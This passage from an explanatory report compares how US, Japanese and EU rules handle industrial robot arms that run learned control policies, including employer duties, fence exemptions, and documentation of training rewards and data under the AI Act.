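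The employer's duty has an advantage over the European definition of substantial modification because it applies every day, whether or not an update was planned or the remedy involves the safety controls. An employer who learns that a new reward makes the arm drop parts has to act, even if a tray is enough to fix the problem. The disadvantage is that OSHA usually examines a robot only after a complaint, an injury or an inspection, and nobody outside the companies involved has to review the learned policy before then.

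Japan also places the main duty on employers. Its Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires a fence or similar protection where contact with a working industrial robot could endanger people. In a notice from December 2013, the labour ministry explained that employers can omit the fence if a risk assessment shows that contact no longer poses a danger, or if the robot system conforms to ISO 10218. The ordinance excludes robots whose motors are all rated at 80 W or less, so these rules do not apply to small robot arms, whatever control policy they run.

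The Japanese definition of an industrial robot covers machines that move automatically based on stored information. A frozen policy is stored information, just like a taught path, so the same rules apply to both. An employer who relies on a risk assessment to remove the fence must consider how the arm moves, but the ordinance doesn't require an explanation of why it learned to move that way.

### Rules on the objective itself

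European authorities can request the source code or programming logic included in a machine's technical documentation if they need it to check compliance. But the European Union defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, and the millions of numbers in a trained network don't fit this definition. "Programming logic" might include the reward, since the reward determines what training favours, but the legislators don't define the phrase. They also don't list rewards, demonstrations or raters' answers among the things an authority can request.

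The AI Act comes closest to a rule on the objective. It requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to cover what the system is designed to optimise for, along with the main design choices and assumptions. It also requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. For machinery, the Commission must now reflect the articles containing these requirements in its delegated acts.

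From August 2028, the developer of a high-risk head detector should therefore have to explain what the training rewarded and whether the images included workers who lean or crouch. The developer of the handover policy won't have to provide similar information, although the policy's reward also affects people's safety. If the raters never saw a dropped object, only the integrator's own risk assessment would be likely to reveal that gap.

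An integrator can voluntarily add the risk assessment's evidence on training and testing to the technical documentation, with a separate file for each version of the reward. An authority could then trace dangerous behaviour to its source. In the United States, lawyers for an injured worker could also demand these files in a lawsuit against the integrator, which gives some companies a reason not to compile them.
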